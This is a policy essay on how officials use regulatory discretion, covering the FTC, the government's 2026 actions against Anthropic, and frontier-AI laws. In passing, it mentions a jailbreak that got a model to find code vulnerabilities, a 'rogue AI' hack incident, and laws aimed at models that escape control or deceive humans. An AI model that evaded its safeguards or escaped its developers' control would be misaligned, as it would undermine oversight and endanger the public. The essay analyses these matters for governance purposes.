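The FTC could still do a good deal under the narrower test. In 1984 it used its power over unfair practices to ban several harsh terms in consumer loans, such as clauses waiving borrowers' right to a defence in court. In the late 1990s it pursued companies that added charges to people's telephone bills without permission. Later it sued a man who had registered some 6,000 misspelled web addresses and trapped visitors in a series of advertisements they could not close. It also acted against a spammer who put strangers' addresses on his emails, which shows that the injured people need not be the company's customers.

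The commission also abandoned many of its unfinished rules from the 1970s. It calculated that one of them, on mobile home warranties, would cost buyers twice as much as it might save them. In other cases, Pertschuk thought fear of Congress mattered more than the evidence. By 1981, he said, the commission had found the health warnings in cigarette advertisements grossly inadequate but hesitated to propose better ones. Congress required stronger warnings three years later.

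Herrine argues that the people in charge narrowed the power more than the 1980 statement did. Extracts from his work in Open Casebook's *History and Structure of US Consumer Protection* say that President Reagan's advisers wanted the FTC to end all cases based on "social theories". Reagan then made one of those advisers, James Miller, the first economist to chair the commission. The later record supports Herrine. Beales, who disagrees with him about the 1970s, says that the FTC almost entirely avoided using its unfairness power in the 1990s and should have used it more. More recently, Herrine's *Unfairness, Reconstructed* reports, consumer protection agencies returned to making rules for whole sectors. The test stayed essentially the same throughout, so it cannot explain these changes by itself, but it required even an ambitious commission to look for evidence of injury.

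### The investigation of Media Matters

In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that ads for companies such as Apple and IBM were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri began investigating the group, but federal courts blocked both investigations. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, which supports Media Matters, recounts that the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, then announced an inquiry into "advertiser boycotts". He and others spoke of "leftists" who wanted to "silence conservative voices".

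In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena. According to the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2025), the commission sought, among other things, the group's budgets, all its studies of advertising on digital platforms, the data and code behind them, and its communications with anyone about labelling content as hate speech or misinformation. Media Matters sued in June.

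The injury test gave the group little protection. It limits what the FTC can declare unlawful, but officials can demand documents long before they have to say who was injured. An advertiser boycott is also mainly a question of competition, and the 1980 statement did not cover unfair methods of competition, the part of the law that the commission had used against North Carolina's dental board.

Media Matters relied on the First Amendment instead. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, finding that the FTC had probably acted with "retaliatory animus", according to MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation called it "almost unheard of" for a court to stop such a demand before the agency has tried to enforce it. In October the appeals court voted two to one to let her order stand. MediaPost's *Court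 Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* notes that the dissenting judge was a Trump appointee.

The appeals judges questioned the FTC's lawyer sharply at a hearing on 13 April 2026 (Dreid, *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe*, 2026). The commission then tried to withdraw its appeal. On 4 May, Media Matters (2026) announced a settlement in which the FTC dropped the demand, promised never to issue a similar one to the group and confirmed that the group was not the target of any investigation. The case settled before the appeals court decided whether Sooknanan had been right, so no court made a final finding of retaliation.

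The evidence of political use is still strong, because two courts thought the commission would probably lose and Ferguson had described his targets by their politics. The FTC also investigated other organisations besides Media Matters. The blog Techdirt, a harsh critic of Ferguson, reported that in June 2026 the FTC sued a transgender health organisation a month after a federal court had found that its investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. In October the appeals court heard a challenge by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, the judges asked how an FTC investigation and the commission's terms for a merger of advertising companies had harmed NewsGuard's business.

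## The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's AI models in 2026

Officials who invoke national security often have to show less than the FTC does under its injury test, and they can keep much of their evidence secret. In 2026 the US government twice used security laws against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In March the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the company's two newest models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone.

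### The quarrel over military use

The fullest public record of what went wrong between Anthropic and the Department of Defense is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

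In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law had been written without AI in mind. He also argued publicly for such limits in a January essay and a February newspaper interview.

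On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security and compel the company to supply it without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. An hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

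### The statutes and the government's reasons

The formal designation of 3 March relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces arose from Congress's worry in 2010 that enemies could attack military computers through a global supply chain. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The government had never publicly designated a company under it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Section 4713 dates from 2018. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the section's wording, which covers anyone who might sabotage a system, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Both statutes are narrower than a public interest standard because they list kinds of acts, but each list ends with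 a general verb.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the department would be depending on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". As evidence he cited the company's insistence on its limits, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and an executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Press reports linked that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

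The department had some reason to worry. Nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model will behave, and the company that trains it has more influence over its behaviour than the army that buys it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A Lawfare analysis that questioned Hegseth's choice of legal tools still described Claude as raising "concerning vendor reliability issues". These are good reasons to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. They are weaker reasons to make a company that sells office software to the navy stop using Claude in its own accounts department.

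Hegseth's threat to contractors affected Anthropic's business before any court ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic described the damage in ways that suited each audience. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation letter left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. In court, the company said it could lose billions of dollars in 2026. The statements are compatible because the court estimate assumed that Hegseth's wider ban would stand.

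### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to bring two cases, because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under section 4713. Lin heard the rest in California. She suspended the government's actions in March and set aside the section 3252 designation on 27 August.

Undisputed evidence showed that once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see users' prompts, change the model or switch it off. To update Claude, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the department and its contractors test before use. In response, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might poison a future version. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings are hidden. Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a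 supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, as the statute requires. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael had supplied it himself. The government admitted that it had no legal basis for banning contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

Lin also found unlawful retaliation, using much the same test that Judge AliKhan later used in ABC's case. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". By April the government was discussing how to work with the company on a new model, Mythos. Lin thought officials who really feared sabotage would not have done either.

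The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on section 4713. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who held that to "manipulate" a system requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot use old versions for ever.

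Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the verbs around "manipulate" show that Congress meant deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

One designation is therefore void and the other still applies. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request.

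The two rulings on the statutes can both be right, because the statutes use different words, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts disagree on motive. Katsas found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. The order of events partly supports him, since Hegseth tied his threat to the contract and made it two days before Amodei publicly refused. But Amodei had already been making his case in public for weeks, and Michael's memo lists the company's public statements among the things that had increased the risk. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business did nothing to protect military software, and he announced it in a post about the company's ideology. Despite the appeals court's ruling, this is strong evidence that officials used the power politically.

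### The executive order of 2 June

During these cases, the White House was working on a gentler policy for AI companies in general. According to PBS, Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the draft order, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final version cut the government's proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

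Under the executive order Trump signed on 2 June, developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The National Security Agency administers secret benchmarks for the models (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Officials had until 1 August to design the framework. The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to a clause quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

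### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Fable 5 was on general release, and Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a smaller group of users.

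Anthropic disabled both models for everybody that day. To block only foreigners, it would have needed to know every user's nationality, and many people reach Claude through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee might use a controlled model without realising it if an office program automatically passes requests to it. Shutting everyone out was the safest way to comply immediately. Although the order was about foreigners, the shutdown also affected American businesses, which gave Commerce a reason to settle quickly.

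The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that Commerce most likely relied on a 2018 export control statute. The statute lets the department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters about sales of computer chips to China. Before this order, it had never used one so broadly or, as far as anyone knows, to control a particular frontier model.

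Most public information about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. It said the letter gave no details, and that officials had described only verbally a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also said outside testers, including the government, had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

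An independent researcher could check the comparison with GPT-5.5 in an afternoon, given the prompts and the code. The government may have had good reason not to publish them, since a working jailbreak is useful to attackers. But it could have named the type of harm it feared, or let an outside expert test whether the technique was more dangerous with Fable than with other models. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to set up a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

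### The withdrawal and the request to OpenAI

Commerce let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists Anthropic's promises, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recorded in a letter seen by Reuters. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He said publicly that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

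Those commitments are themselves open-ended. They cover future models, and Commerce will judge whether Anthropic has cooperated enough. Like Skydance after the FCC approved its merger, Anthropic has little reason to challenge its promises in court.

OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

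### Is a voluntary scheme a licence?

Formally, developers don't need permission to release a model in the United States. The Cato Institute, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, calls the voluntary testing arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It argues that companies that skip the tests will probably face retaliation.

The Fable case does not show that. Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing before the launch. The company had no scheme to refuse, because the framework under the June order was not due for another seven weeks. This was arguably worse for developers, because a company that had cooperated still lost its product overnight. An ordinary licence holder can at least expect to keep the licence while obeying its conditions.

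OpenAI's case is better evidence for Cato's view. An official's request is easy to decline if refusing has no consequences, but to release GPT-5.6 as planned, OpenAI would have had to ignore that the government had just taken a competitor's best model off the market. In late June 2026, the government's informal approval therefore functioned much like a licence for the leading developers.

The voluntary scheme worked as a disguised licence, but without a licence's protections. An applicant for a licence usually knows what to submit and what standard to meet, and can appeal against a refusal, whereas a company that agrees to wait has no refusal to appeal against. The disguised licence might still be temporary. If a developer declined the evaluation, released its model on time and suffered no consequences, the scheme would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper.

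### Emergency, retaliation or improvisation

The most favourable explanation of the June directive is that officials faced an urgent danger and used the one power that could stop it that day. They may have had intelligence they could not share. The CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. But the government could also ask a company to hold back a model, as it did with OpenAI, and nobody has said whether it asked Anthropic before issuing the order.

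The government's history with Anthropic makes retaliation plausible. Commerce acted three months after the Pentagon's designation and did not restrict GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could do the same things. But the evidence of retaliation is much weaker than in the Pentagon case. No official publicly linked the directive to Anthropic's opinions, agencies had been working with the company on Mythos since April, and Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. The government also restrained OpenAI, though more gently.

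Improvisation best explains why the order applied to foreigners. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, so the ban matched export control law, which is about foreigners, better than it matched the danger that officials reportedly described. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have had no alternative to private, one-off directives. The other explanations could still be true, because an official who has to make up a procedure can also use it to retaliate.

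The directive is a doubtful case under the test for drift. Congress wrote the export statute to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries, and a model that finds flaws in software could qualify. Whether this model did depends on evidence the government has not released. The section 3252 designation fails the test more clearly, because Congress was worried about covert sabotage and officials had no evidence that Anthropic was planning any. Competitors gained from both actions. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Cato reports that a private organisation it does not name raised the alarm about Fable. Neither fact shows capture, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

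A change in how a mandate is used must also last to count as drift. The Commerce Department withdrew its directive, though it kept the threat. Section 4713 is more likely to drift because, if the appeals court's reading survives, any later secretary can apply it to a contractor that openly insists on limits.

The most useful new evidence in the Pentagon case would be a document, written before the quarrel became public, that described Anthropic as a possible saboteur. Lin found none, and every record the government offered to support the designation dated from 2 March or later. It would also help to know whether another supplier had quietly kept similar limits in its contract without being designated. For the June directive, investigators would need the order, the report behind it and the messages between Commerce, the Pentagon and the White House in the days before. They would also need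 to try the same jailbreak on other companies' models. Retaliation would look much more likely if GPT-5.5 gave the same help and Commerce knew it, but if only Fable gave dangerous help, the officials faced a real emergency.

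## How much discretion today's AI safety laws leave

In 2026, officials acted against Anthropic under statutes that Congress had written for other dangers. Legislators have also been writing laws for frontier models, and these vary widely in how much discretion they leave officials. California's law measures harm in deaths and dollars. The European Union's law covers harm to "the society as a whole", and a bill in Congress would ban AI models based on what they might lead to.

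### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It addresses only "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition also requires that the incident involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

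Most complaints about AI fall outside this definition. If a chatbot encouraged a thousand users to harm themselves, their injuries would not qualify because they would not come from a single incident. An official's disapproval of the chatbot would be an even weaker basis for action.

California requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The state does not approve models before their release. Each company therefore writes much of the standard that binds it, and can make violations less likely by promising little. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The state's Department of Technology reviews the main definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

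Within a year, SB 53's narrow wording had left out an incident that *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls the OpenAI hack. Under the act, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued OpenAI anyway. His office announced a subpoena in its investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). SB 53 punishes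 false statements, missing reports and developers' failures to follow their own safety frameworks, but not endangering the public. An attorney general who wants to punish the danger itself needs another law, probably a broader one, so a narrow AI statute does not necessarily reduce officials' discretion. Bonta has since joined a state senator in proposing what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls "speed limits" on AI development.

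New York's legislature passed a more open-ended bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

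In one respect, the June text limited officials more than California's law does. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the June text counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, whereas California requires only a foreseeable and material risk. Unlike California's law, the final act lets officials write rules as well as enforce them. This power goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, so the state's financial regulator could add duties that legislators never considered. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

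### Society as a whole

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The phrase covers significant harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", if the harm comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate other models as posing it, and a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider.

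Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks. The Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to withdraw a model. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fines.

The reference to society could allow moralism. Suppose a commissioner believed that AI companions discouraged young people from marrying. Fewer marriages might count as a negative effect on society as a whole, even if every user was content. The commissioner would still have to show that the effect was significant and came from advanced capabilities, which is harder if a simpler chatbot would have the same effect. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, makes the phrase more specific. Companies that sign it must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Of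 these, only manipulation leaves officials much room to apply their own opinions about what people ought to believe.

In 2026 EU legislators also amended the act to ban AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in December that the ban had begun to apply. Although the ban concerns sexual images, it leaves little room for moralism because it names the product and protects identifiable victims. It also shows that legislators can name a new harm in the law instead of relying on officials to read it into a general phrase. But doing so took an amendment, and people suffered the harm in the meantime.

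### Banning what a model could lead to

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban AI systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, as well as systems that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would also have to stop developing models trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

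The bill's most open-ended part covers "precursor" traits, defined as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names others, including the capacities to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

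It is much easier to show that a model has a capacity than that it has caused harm. Any model that can play poker well or voice a liar in a story has some capacity to deceive humans. The sponsors' press release said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, which, as Reason points out, would make the leading companies' current products illegal. If every large developer were breaking the law, officials would have to choose whom to prosecute, and they could choose a company whose chief executive had criticised them. The choice would matter because Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The sponsors' summary also counts "undermining the U.S. government" as a way of disempowering humanity, and an official could stretch that phrase to cover a model that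 was good at writing opposition campaign material.

Supporters of the bill have a reply that did not apply to broadcasting or the bar. If a model might become able to resist its developers, proof of harm could come too late for anyone to act on it. Supporters want to stop companies from building more capable models, so they partly intend the bill to cover today's leading ones. The Federal Trade Commission's injury test would do little against such a danger. This argument supports acting early, but legislators could do that with a list of measured capabilities and a specified test for each. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

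After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed this kind of licensing to the Senate in May 2023, asking for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful models. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also proposed licensing in 2023, and a later bipartisan Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have put that office in the Commerce Department.

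Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of 2025 would make federal testing compulsory, with fines of at least $1 million a day. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill's "adverse" incidents include loss of control, attacks on infrastructure, and major harm to civil liberties, economic competition or labour markets. The definition would cover both a model that helped a terrorist and one that put many translators out of work, though these are all real concerns. The bill would also require officials to study options for extreme cases, including nationalisation.

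### Socialist values and "woke AI"

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, openly put the government's values into law. Companies that offer these services to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators enforce the rules. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test their models with at least 2,000 questions and make sure at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable.

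Political control was the purpose of these rules from the start, so they are not an example of drift. They do show that precision is a limited safeguard. A company that follows the standard knows how many questions it has to pass, which makes censorship more predictable but no less political. The same rules also ban discrimination and require respect for privacy, so a regulator can enforce both ordinary consumer protection and political obedience through one review.

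President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, has a much smaller reach because it applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It does not restrict what developers sell to anyone else. Agencies may buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and vendors must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

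The danger is that officials could judge neutrality by their own politics, though a government can reasonably want a model that gets historical facts right, and any customer may turn down a product. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and gives no example from the right. A fair test would be how agencies treat a company the president likes. Earlier in the month of the order, xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler in public posts, and days later the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The award broke no rule because it came before the order, but an agency that later dropped a rival for being too progressive and kept Grok after a similar episode would be using the order politically. When Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, "woke" was one of the words he used. Large contracts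 also affect other customers, because a developer may prefer to train one model that suits the government rather than maintain two.

### The powers compared

| Law or proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | Sanction | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Broken framework, missing report or false statement about risks of over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Developer writes the framework; attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation | Court hears every penalty case |
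| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar duties and the same definition of catastrophic risk | New office in the financial regulator; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | State courts |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Significant harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model | Request to reconsider; EU Court of Justice |
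| EU nudification ban | Fake nude images of real people; AI-generated child abuse material | Mainly national regulators | Up to 7% of turnover or €35 million | National courts |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Superintelligence, or one trait that "could lead to" it | New federal department; prosecutors | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Criminal trial; ordinary suits against agencies |
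| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Releasing an advanced model without federal testing | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Ordinary suits against agencies |
| China's generative AI rules | Content against "core socialist values", among other things | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Warning; suspension of the service | General administrative law |
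| US order on "woke AI" | Untruthful or ideologically slanted models sold to the government | Agency buying the model | Loss of the contract; removal costs | Contract disputes |

### Who gains from AI rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, safety advocates exaggerate the dangers of AI so that governments adopt rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. The history of licensing boards gives the accusation some weight, since the people who asked for licensing were usually already in the trade. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before, and it already published a safety framework like the one the law requires.

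However, SB 53 is poor evidence for the theory. Its heaviest duties cover only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they apply to Anthropic but not to a new competitor. Some of the loudest advocates also have no product to protect. A British bill to prevent superintelligence came from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

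The record up to 2025 mostly shows large developers resisting binding rules. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Technology industry lobbying then weakened SB 53 as well, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025). In *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, the law firm Fisher Phillips described the final RAISE Act as "narrower and less punitive" than the June version. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws.

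For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, whose main concern was that industry influence would produce weak regulation, none at all, or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues reach the agenda, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews record informed opinion and do not measure how much any company changed a law.

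Lobbying a legislature for weaker rules can serve the industry at the public's expense, but it is not drift, because there is no mandate yet to redirect. Daniel Carpenter, who wrote about capture with David Moss, calls it "corrosive" capture when an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep out competitors. There is much better evidence of this kind of influence over AI rules than of a plot to exclude rivals.

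Licensing could change this. A start-up would have to win approval before earning anything, while an established developer could pay for the process out of existing sales. The industry's position is also shifting. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for more government oversight, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). They may be sincerely frightened by what they are building, but their specific proposals will be better evidence of their motives than their tone. For example, a proposal that exempted small developers would be hard to explain as an attempt to exclude them.

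Industry could also gain influence through private auditors. California passed two laws in September 2026 that let independent organisations assess AI models and create a state registry of auditors. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement. The registry has standards for independence, which will matter if developers choose and pay their own auditors.

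### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most work) benefits all of humanity. It later put its business into a for-profit subsidiary. In autumn 2024, when OpenAI was planning to remove the business from the non-profit's control, the consumer group Public Citizen asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene.

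The letter, Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, invoked section 284, which lets Delaware revoke a charter for misuse. Public Citizen argued that the business had controlled the non-profit since November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him under pressure from investors and others and lost the members who had opposed him. It also complained that OpenAI had closed its safety team and rushed out a voice product with known risks. It wanted the non-profit dissolved and its assets, which it put at well over $30 billion, given to an independent charity.

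A court could handle the complaint about control. Delaware had once dissolved a "non-profit" club whose real purpose was profit, and a judge could tell from emails and board minutes who was giving the orders. But section 284 gives a judge no guidance on questions of product safety, such as whether OpenAI released a voice feature too early.

Neither attorney general sued to revoke the charter. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and worked with Bonta in California. After they pressed OpenAI, it agreed to keep the non-profit in charge. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the terms on which Jennings agreed not to object:

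- The non-profit alone appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the non-profit's board can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on its board.
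- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These terms are more useful than a threat of dissolution, which would have harmed employees and customers and might have done nothing for safety. They also don't require the attorney general to judge each model. But the two officials negotiated them, and no court tested whether each one was justified. Bonta announced that OpenAI had also promised to remain in California. That promise helps the state's economy but has no obvious connection with protecting charitable assets or preventing an AI disaster.

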